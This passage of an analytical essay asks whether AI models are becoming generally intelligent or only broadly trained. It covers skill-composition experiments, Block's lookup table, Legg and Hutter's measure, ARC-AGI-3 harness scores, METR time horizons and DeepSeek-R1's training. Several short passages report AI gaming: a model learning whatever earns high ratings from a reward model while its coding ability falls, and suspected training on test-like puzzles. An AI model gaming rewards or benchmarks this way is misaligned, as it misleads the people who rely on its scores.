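Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, controlled what the model had practised by inventing functions that change a string of letters, so it couldn't have met the problems before. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles every letter, applying *f* and then *g* turns "cat" into "tac" and then "ttaacc". The model first learned the functions individually by next-word prediction, then practised either single functions or combinations by reinforcement learning. The published training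 data contain 500,000 problems for each level of difficulty.

Yuan and colleagues found that a language model that practised single functions became very good at them but still failed to combine them. Practice on even simple combinations taught it to handle new ones, including longer chains than it had practised. This ability to combine skills also carried over to a different kind of task, as long as the model already knew the separate skills for that task. Next-word training on the same data had none of these effects.

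So combining skills seems to be itself a skill that a model can learn on some tasks and use on others. It may be one of Russell's domain-independent methods, and the model learned it in training without anyone writing it down, but it needed some combined problems to learn from.

A model may need to train on only a few combinations of skills before it can handle the rest. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) describes a transformer that learned to apply chains of five functions. Each place in the chain could hold one of four functions or be left empty, which allows 5⁵, or 3,125, chains. A network trained on between 30 and 100 of them could do the rest almost perfectly if it wrote out its steps, but one trained only on single functions could not.

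*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from experiments with chains of three to five calculations in a finite number system similar to clock arithmetic. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the model's earlier training had included some chains of two calculations, but otherwise it didn't help at all, even though the model could already do each calculation on its own. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

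The length of the practice problems might explain the difference. Suppose a model that has never seen a chain passes a result correctly from one step to the next one time in five. It will solve about a fifth of two-step chains, which gives the training algorithm plenty of successes to reinforce. A five-step chain needs four correct handovers, so the model will solve about one in 625. If every attempt at a task fails, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. According to Barber and Denain, several people in the industry want a model to succeed at a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before they use that task for training.

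The shape of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 4, 7 and 8 can make 30 as (8 + 2) × (7 − 4), or 40 as 8 × (7 − (4 ÷ 2)). The models learned to use more numbers than they had practised with and to build expressions of new shapes. They mastered balanced expressions like the one for 30 first, and kept having trouble with those like the one for 40, where the complicated part is on the right, possibly because the model has to write "8 ×" before it has worked out what to multiply by.

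### Why practising the parts is not enough

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single skills with training on combined tasks. The tasks involved five ways that programs store data, the simplest of which is a list. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 into the list 1, 2, 3 at a given position. A combined task might be to insert the 4, delete the first number, insert a 5 and give the final list. The researchers trained the models on small problems, for the same number of steps either way, and tested them on problems up to several times as large.

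Training models on single operations barely improved their performance on combined tasks, while training on combined tasks generally improved both. The gap was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to merge at the end. Models trained on the single operations performed them almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the combined task soon fell to nearly zero as the problems got bigger. Models trained on combined tasks did much better, though their accuracy also fell sharply.

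Skills trained one at a time can fail in combined tasks partly because errors accumulate over a long task. He and colleagues also prove that a low error rate in practice guarantees little if combined tasks produce situations that practice rarely covered. Suppose a model gets every step right except in one awkward situation that makes up 1% of its practice, so it scores 99% on single steps. If that situation makes up 20% of the steps in combined tasks, the chance of getting through ten steps without meeting it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The model will therefore fail nearly nine ten-step tasks out of ten.

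Training on combined tasks is safer than training on single skills, because a model can't do a combined task well without doing its first step well. He and his colleagues found the same asymmetry in a small trial where tasks required a model to call other software either once or several times. But training on combinations helped only modestly when a task required a skill the model hadn't practised.

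This is evidence against the simplest version of the patchwork view, but it is less of a problem for AI companies, which can add combined tasks to the training. They then have to choose which combinations to include, but the experiments with chains suggest that training on a small sample could prepare a model for a great many others.

### Skills that have to merge

In most of these experiments, the model solves a combined problem by using the result of one step in another. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied combinations that need more than this. They wrote 40 programs that generate mathematical problems and trained models on two kinds of problem separately, with 1,000 training problems in each experiment. They then tested the models on problems that require both skills at once.

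One pair of skills was finding the largest number that divides two whole numbers and finding where a polynomial equals zero. The combined problem was to find the largest polynomial that divides two others. For *x*² − 1 and *x*² − 3*x* + 2, the answer is *x* − 1, because the first is (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) and the second is (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). A pupil who has learned both skills still has to notice that *x* − 1 can be treated like a prime factor of a whole number.

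The models improved a lot at the separate skills, but in almost every case this didn't reliably help them solve problems that combined them. When Sun and colleagues tested problems where the practised method didn't work and the model had to find another, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. In one case where the model had done unusually well before training, it got worse afterward, apparently because it relied too heavily on the practised method. Training did carry over to harder problems of the same kind. On one type of logic puzzle, it raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and by 53 points at a higher one.

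These models had about 7 billion weights and are weak by the standards of 2026, so their failures don't show that the best models would fail too. Sun and colleagues also left every combined problem out of the training, and the models of Yuan and He did badly under the same condition. A few merged examples in the training might have been enough. But merging two skills seems harder to learn from a sample than chaining them, because each pair of skills can require a different insight.

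### What mathematics does for other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined whether training on mathematics improves abilities that have little to do with it. They tested more than 20 models that others had trained to reason, and most of those that did well in mathematics didn't do correspondingly well elsewhere. The training method seemed to matter most, so they compared two methods by training two copies of the same model on the same mathematical problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. The table shows the two copies' scores out of 100.

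| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Writing code | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both worked for mathematics, but imitation damaged several other abilities. Reinforcement learning improved all of them at least slightly, although the model had practised only mathematics. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the network's internal activity much less than imitation did, which may be why the model kept its other skills.

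Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish with a clear answer rather than from skills carrying over. That would raise the model's scores in many subjects without making it any better at planning or science. The model had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, and its score of 10 on simple questions about a conversation suggests that it often failed to give an answer in a usable form. The planning scores also fit this explanation, because both methods raised them from about 11 to between 65 and 70.

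The gain in coding is harder to explain this way, since imitation made the same model worse at it. So mathematics transfers to some extent, but unevenly. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than other tasks do.

### New ability or better odds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning may not add any ability to a model, because it can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. It reports that the original model could already produce the lines of reasoning found in the trained model, and that the range of problems a model can solve often shrinks as training goes on. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new lines of reasoning.

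The evidence comes from letting both models try each problem many times. Suppose the original model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and the trained model in 60%. If each gets 256 attempts, the original model has a 99.4% chance of at least one success and the trained model is practically certain of one, so the difference nearly disappears. On this view, training makes the model more likely to solve problems it could already solve occasionally, but does not enable it to solve new ones.

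Yuan and colleagues reply that this pattern appears only on tasks where the original model already does well when given enough attempts. They argue that combining old skills is a real way to acquire new ones, in people as well as machines. A person who can drive and read a map still has to learn to do both at once before she can navigate.

This dispute is partly about words. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so a correct solution is always "already there" in some sense. Reinforcement learning can make that solution reliable if the model would find it in a feasible number of attempts. Otherwise, a builder has to provide easier problems that lead up to it, and *Select and Improve* shows how much those can matter. A collection of environments therefore doesn't automatically create every skill that somebody can grade, and a lot depends on what the model learned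 from text beforehand.

### The student with 10,000 hours of practice

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the need for so many training environments is itself a sign that something is missing. He discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*). Sutskever was puzzled that models do so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, may introduce a second one and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects that companies, perhaps unintentionally, choose environments that resemble the tests they want their models to pass.

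Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so, because companies collect every competition problem ever written and generate more.

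Patel says a company can either add training environments until they cover good judgement in software as well as competitions, or look for a way of learning that lets practice in one environment improve performance in others. Sutskever favours the second approach. He says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and considers this the most fundamental problem.

One objection is that people inherit from evolution much of what they would otherwise need to practice. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which may partly explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But our ancestors didn't write programs or do algebra, so evolution can't have prepared people for those skills specifically. He concludes that people must have a better way of learning. This is close to the breakthrough view, except that Sutskever expects a principle of machine learning, while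 Russell lists several missing abilities. Sutskever said he had ideas about what the principle was but couldn't discuss them, so nobody else can judge them.

Sutskever's argument is weaker where it relies on the students. Patel asked what had prepared the better student before those 100 hours, and Sutskever could only say that the student had "it". "It" might be a better way of learning, or years of thinking about other things that turned out to be useful. Evolution could also have given people abilities, such as language, that help with algebra but didn't evolve for it. Experiments by Huan and Yuan show that models carry some skills over to new work, so Sutskever's claim has to be about how much they carry over compared with people.

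### If the training were broad enough

A defender of the environments can reply that a model doesn't have to learn as people do. If it has practised enough kinds of work, nearly every new task will resemble one it has done before, and it will need to combine skills it already has more often than learn new ones.

A simple calculation shows why training a model on more skills could suddenly make it much more capable. Suppose every task needs five skills, picked at random from all the skills people use. A model that has practised 90% of the skills will have all five for 0.9⁵, or 59%, of tasks, and one that has practised 99% will have all five for 95% of tasks. The first model would seem very good at some jobs and very bad at others, much as Sutskever describes, and adding more training environments would remove most of this unevenness.

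This reply depends on the model being able to combine whatever skills it has practised. The evidence that it can is fairly good when the skills are used one after another, but poor when they have to merge. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of skills. If new kinds of work keep appearing, someone has to keep building environments for them, and the model will be general only in the "can do" sense.

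A company can improve its model by adding environments whether or not skills carry over to untrained tasks, so better models alone won't settle the question. A more useful experiment would set aside some kinds of work before training begins. Researchers could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, giving each copy the same total amount of training so that only its variety differed. They could then measure how much practice each copy needs to become good at the work they had set aside.

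Suppose the copy trained in 10 environments needs 10,000 attempts to learn an unfamiliar job, the copy trained in 100 needs 1,000, and the copy trained in 1,000 needs 100. If this happened even for jobs unlike the training, training in more environments would be producing the general learning ability that Sutskever thinks is missing. If the number of attempts fell only for jobs much like the practised ones, he would be right that the companies are filling in gaps one at a time. The jobs would have to be new, because a language model has already read about nearly every existing one. Researchers could use an invented game with rules like the chess club's, and give people the same rules to see how much practice they need.

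## How could one tell a general system from a very broad collection of skills?

A system that has practised everything in a test can pass it without being able to do anything else. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme system of this kind. A large team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which the second person always answers sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply from the judge, the machine does the same with the stored conversations that match the whole exchange so far, until the hour ends.

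Block's hypothetical machine would do well at Turing's game of typed conversation, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who seems to play well against two chess grandmasters at once, but only copies each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, not just on the answers.

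Block's machine is the extreme case of a collection of narrow skills. Each stored line handles one situation, and only a search for matching text connects the lines.

### A table too big for the universe

Block estimates the size of the table by assuming that English has 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) mentions an upper limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any process people could observe. On Block's figures, the number of possible conversations passes that limit at the ninth sentence. Stuart Shieber, who examines Block's argument in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, has estimated that a table as big as the known universe would cover less than a minute of conversation.

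Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. That is enough to refute a definition, but anyone who tests a real machine can rule out that it works like Block's. A program that talks sensibly for an hour and fits inside a building can't store a reply for every possible conversation, so it must work out many of its answers from something smaller than a complete list. Aaronson describes the argument that we can explain such a compact program only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

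Shieber defines an agent as intelligent if it can answer sensibly whatever the judge types, without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had already objected that a condition of this kind concedes his point, because it concerns what happens inside the machine. The condition does concern the inside of the machine, but people can measure a computer's memory without understanding its program.

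Compactness can also be a matter of degree. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) scores a table by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries by the total number of bits they take up. A table of 1,000 entries with 10 bits each scores about 10/10,000, or 0.001. With a million entries it scores about 20/10,000,000, or 0.000002, so the score falls as the table grows. This seems too harsh on knowledge, since memorising a dictionary doesn't make someone less intelligent, but it captures why a long list of separate answers is poor evidence of generality.

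Drew McDermott isn't sure that even the giant table is stupid. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he points out that nobody would have to write the entries. If researchers had a program that simulated a mind, another program could work out all its possible replies in advance and store them. McDermott thinks that anyone who called the original program intelligent should say the same of the table. But this wouldn't help the patchwork view, because somebody would have to build the intelligent program first.

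Language models are much smaller than Block's table, but their training text is so large that a judge seldom knows whether a question is new to them. Millière and Buckner write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that GPT-4 can seem like a thought experiment come to life.

A judge could avoid this by choosing questions at random from all the possible ones. By Shieber's calculation, a machine that can answer fewer than half of them would get more than 75 of 100 random questions right less than once in 500 tests. With 200 questions, the same formula gives less than once in about 270,000 tests for a score above three-quarters. So a fairly short test can establish a very broad ability. For general intelligence, however, nobody has a list of all possible tasks, so test writers choose from the ones they can think of.

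### Every environment a computer could simulate

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter supplied such a list, at least in mathematics. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines the intelligence of any agent, human or machine, with one formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, such as a game or a job, which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that could simulate the environment. Σ means adding up the results for every environment a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

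Each extra bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight. The reward earned in a game that takes a 10-bit program is multiplied by 1/1,024, and the reward in one that takes 20 bits by about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weighting matters because without one the sum over infinitely many environments might not be finite.

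Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and *K* cannot be computed in general. To show that a 20-bit program is the shortest for a game, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running after a year, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

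A collection of specialists could score surprisingly well on the formula. The weights shrink so fast that a finite number of environments carries nearly all the weight, and in principle a large enough set of specialists could cover them. But nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it would have to work that out from what it observes before it could use the right specialist. Its score would be the same whether it had learned how to do this or its builders had put in every case by hand.

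### What a skill costs

The computer scientist François Chollet thinks the way a system got its skills is what matters. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the new tasks are from that experience.

Two programs might play a new board game equally well, even though one learned to play in 20 games and the other needed a million practice games and a strategy guide written by its programmers. A tournament would rank them equally, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. He argues that developers can use unlimited built-in knowledge or practice to produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that hardly generalises.

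Developers can therefore add skills to a system, sometimes by paying for training environments, but a skill added this way is no evidence that the system could have learned it efficiently. Even a million such skills give no reason to expect the system to cope with a new task. The Berlin assistant would score well on chess, translation and routes, but Chollet would want to see how it handled the house rule.

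The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word, since an old judge who learns new things slowly may still be very intelligent. Chollet's definition also requires comparing what people and machines start with, and nobody can say how much knowledge evolution gave people. He therefore sets tasks that need only what nearly everyone knows, such as that objects don't vanish when something covers them.

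### Games without instructions

Chollet's first test of this kind, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The player sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, and has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2020 the best entry in a competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did badly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

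The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that models have since gained some of their skill by training on puzzles similar to those in the test. A company can have a model generate millions of such puzzles, check the solutions and train on them. As evidence, the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a trial in which Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the instructions included neither the code nor the name of the test.

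ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. To keep the games different from one another, the designers checked whether a single program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions.

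Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one.

The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of moves a fairly good human player needed by the number the machine needed, then squaring the result. If the person took 10 moves, a machine that took 20 gets 25%, and one that took 100 gets 1%. Squaring increases the penalty for trying things at random until something works.

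At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

### Model or harness?

A harness is software around a model that gives it things like tools, memory and repeated calls. The foundation had at first refused to use one for official scores. In a trial before the launch, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that scores from a harness designed around particular games reflect its designers' intelligence more than the model's.

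The two harnesses for Astra differ mainly in memory, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. The table shows the scores for different amounts of reasoning.

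| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and only its own notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this as a sign that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol used the Standard harness.

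But memory doesn't tell anyone how to play. A person who forgot everything after each move except what she had written down would do badly at many games, and curing her amnesia would fix that without teaching her the rules. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported large gains for Sol from the same kind of memory. Even tripling 7.8% would give only about 23%, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra probably comes from the models. The harness seems to let Astra use a general ability it already has, which the Duke harness didn't do for Opus on the second game.

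ARC Prize now reports both results, using the Standard harness to compare all models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer made for it. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed with the Standard harness too. This is reasonable, since knowing what to write down is useful in almost any subject, and Astra is evidently not yet very good at it.

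Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. In another setup, it could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. This is much like Drexler's service for making new services. Astra ended up with a collection of specialised programs, but it wrote them while working out the game, so its generality produced the collection rather than resulting from it.

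ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at the launch that beating the test wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, while the world is much less tidy.

Chollet's own definition suggests another reason for caution, because the score counts the moves a model makes during the test but not its practice beforehand. Outsiders don't know how many similar games were in Astra's training. Keeping most of the test games private and unlike the public ones makes it harder to get a high score through such practice, but perhaps not impossible.

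### Ten abilities and one average

Hendrycks and colleagues took the opposite approach and listed what a generally intelligent adult can do. Their checklist is based on a theory of human abilities that has three levels. *M3GIA* (2024) describes these as general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The checklist's ten abilities belong to the middle level.

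GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for solving unfamiliar problems on the spot and GPT-5 scored 7, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the rise in total score from 27% to 57%. The separate marks show where a system is weak, but even a perfect total would not prove that it is general, because ten specialist systems could reach 100% between them if a simple program sent each question to the right one. A large vocabulary is a fairly good sign that a person reasons well, but the two need not go together in a machine, since its builders can give it a dictionary and nothing else.

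An average also lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Multiplying the ten marks instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a score of zero, because it can't store new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* supports the clear comparison with a well-educated adult, but notes that the definition doesn't settle whether performing tasks when prompted is enough. A chatbot that can do every task on the list but never starts one might or might not count as AGI.

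Some researchers have looked for the top level of the theory in machines by applying the statistics of human intelligence tests to large numbers of language models. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor accounts for much of the difference between them. This is much weaker evidence of general intelligence than it sounds, because such a factor can appear without any general ability, as with Thomson's dice or the Berlin assistants on faster and slower computers. Model size and the amount of training are obvious common causes of performance across tests. Many of the models are also modified copies of a few originals, so they aren't independent cases.

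### Already here, or nowhere

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, four academics at the University of California and the University of Virginia answer yes and consider the matter settled (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). According to Erika Johnson's account for UC San Diego, they look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of relying on one test. The lowest level is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because hardly any people achieve it. They think the best language models have reached the first two levels.

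They point out that this is how we judge other people, whose brains we can't inspect either. They also complain, in a passage quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), that sceptics respond to each success by predicting failure at something slightly harder. A version of this complaint applies to ARC Prize, which has twice replaced its test with a harder one. But Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed the same since 2019, and by that definition an olympiad medal is little evidence of intelligence until one knows how much practice went into it.

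Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks at AT&T, rejects the question. Like Goldfeder and his colleagues, he regards people as specialists, so he thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence. His argument depends on how many tasks there could be. Three signals that are each on or off can form 8 patterns, and there are 2⁸, or 256, ways of answering yes or no to each pattern. With ten signals, that number has 309 digits. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so a brain can learn only an extremely small share of the possible ways to classify what the eye sends it.

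The counting is right, but nearly all of those tasks have no pattern. To do one of them, somebody would have to memorise a separate answer for every possible image, as in Block's table. Legg and Hutter's formula gives such tasks almost no weight, because the shortest program for each is enormously long. A person can therefore fail at almost every possible task and still have a high universal intelligence. LeCun and Legg disagree about which tasks should count. People who call someone generally intelligent usually have in mind the tasks that might come up, rather than all possible tasks or the mathematically simplest ones.

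Chen and colleagues consider LeCun's kind of view coherent but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. If a combination of specialist systems ever matched people at nearly everything, Chen and colleagues could say that general intelligence had emerged. LeCun would say that engineers had built another broad specialist, and he could still ask how fast it learned a game nobody had prepared it for.

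## Have the breakthroughs Russell named arrived, and did anyone have to understand them?

People who disagree about what makes a system general can still check Russell's list of missing abilities one by one. In a 2019 interview with Wiederstein, Russell named a real understanding of language, control over one's own thinking, cumulative learning, and planning over long periods. At the time, the best language models could do little more than write plausible paragraphs.

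### The chemistry exam

Russell's test for language was whether a machine could read a chemistry textbook, solve exam problems that weren't multiple choice, and show how it got its answers. By 2025 models had come fairly close. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that scored 71.5% on a set of doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but those questions are multiple choice. The model also scored 79.8% on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school pupils. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is unlikely to work, but the competition marks only the answer, not the reasoning.

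Mathematics has a stricter check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer confirm that every line follows from the ones before. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The Lean proofs come close to what Russell meant by solving problems for the right reasons. Chemistry has nothing quite like them, because a chemist's argument depends on facts about substances as well as on logic.

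The textbook half of the test is harder to judge because DeepSeek's model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the contents of 20 million textbooks. These very likely included many chemistry books and worked exam papers. Russell wanted a machine that could learn a lot from one book. A fairer test would be to give the model a textbook about an imaginary chemistry, with its own elements and laws, and then an exam on it.

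Nobody programmed these models with grammar or chemistry. Most of their progress in language since 2019 came from larger networks and far more text.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to check its work

Control over one's own thinking is the best documented of these abilities, because *DeepSeek-R1* explains the training in detail. The engineers first made a version called R1-Zero. They started with a model that had only learned to predict text and told it to write out its reasoning before answering each question. They collected 16 answers to every question, which could differ because a model chooses each word partly at random.

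A program then marked the answers by comparing final mathematical results with the correct ones and running code on test cases. The model received a second reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but nobody marked the reasoning itself.

The training algorithm compares each answer's reward, *r*, with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

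Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and all 16 keep to the format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to *A*. If only one answer is right, its *A* is 3.87, so a rare success has more than twice the effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

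DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and kept the most common result. A separate version trained only to imitate a few thousand readable solutions scored 59.0%.

R1-Zero's answers also got much longer, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common, no doubt partly because there was more text. *DeepSeek-R1* prints an example of this kind of reasoning, in which the model is solving for a whole number *n* that makes *n*⁴ + 289 a perfect square. The model writes that its work so far seems too simple, rechecks the steps and concludes that they are correct. It then finds *n* = 12 and, before answering, confirms that 12⁴ + 289 is 21,025, which is 145².

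DeepSeek's researchers describe an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero suddenly began to write "wait" and reconsider. The word hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between rounds 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after round 8,000. But at round 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum answer length, and the researchers attribute a jump in scores and length to that change. It may also explain some of the increase in "wait". The model had also already been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning, including answers from OpenAI's models that other people had posted on the Web. These rounds of training probably made a pattern from that text much more common, rather than creating a new one.

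This resembles Russell's rational metareasoning, in which a player does whichever calculation is most likely to improve her decision. The finished model, R1, writes less on easy problems and more on hard ones, as that theory recommends, but it still writes more than it needs to on some easy ones. This is partly because a right answer gets the same reward after 30,000 tokens as after 300, so nothing in the reward trains the model to account for the time it uses. Anyone designing the model from Russell's theory would have made it account for that time from the start.

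The method also needs a reliable way to mark answers. For general requests, DeepSeek used a second model to rate how helpful each answer was. With too much of this training, the ratings kept rising while performance in programming contests fell, because the model was learning whatever earned high ratings. DeepSeek therefore used these ratings only in the last 400 of 1,700 rounds of the final stage. R1-Zero was also poor at following instructions and mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. People had to add several more stages of training to turn it into R1, which raised its score for following instructions from 46.6% to 83.3%.

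### Sixteen hours of work

Russell considered planning over long periods the most important of these breakthroughs. He told Ford that no system made only of deep learning could organise a holiday or the building of a factory. Such a system would need billions of examples to learn how to build a factory, and that many don't exist.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon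 of at least 16 hours.

Russell estimates that a person sends about 500 muscle commands a second, which comes to about 29 million in 16 hours of work. No model completes a task that long by looking ahead one small step at a time.

But METR warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a correction to its method in March 2026 lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. A horizon is also the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model fails half the time. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, and the model's successes were independent, it would finish the project about one time in 32. And tasks that have a clear goal and can be done on a computer are easier than most long projects, such as building a factory, where neighbours may object and suppliers may go bankrupt.

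Russell doubted that machines could invent the large steps that make long plans possible, such as "fly to Paris". Language models mostly haven't had to invent them. A model asked to speed up a website might measure each page, find the slowest, change one thing and measure again. It learned these steps from what programmers have written. Russell says that people also get most of their large steps from civilization's library, and the models have been trained on a good part of it.

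The better evidence of invention comes from the programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each program turned a long series of moves, such as the route through a maze, into one step that Astra could use in a plan. But programming textbooks already teach path-finding, and nobody has shown that a model can develop a set of such steps in a field where people have none.

Russell's examples were often physical tasks, such as driving or laying a table, where machines are further behind. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) says that nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. It identifies no obstacle in principle and suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks.

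### Lessons that last

Language models have the furthest to go in cumulative learning. They are good at learning new things quickly, but not at retaining them. If someone explains an invented word to a model, it can use the word correctly straight away, much as Russell's child recognises giraffes after seeing one drawing. But in the usual design the weights stop changing when training ends, so the model doesn't retain the word after the conversation. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

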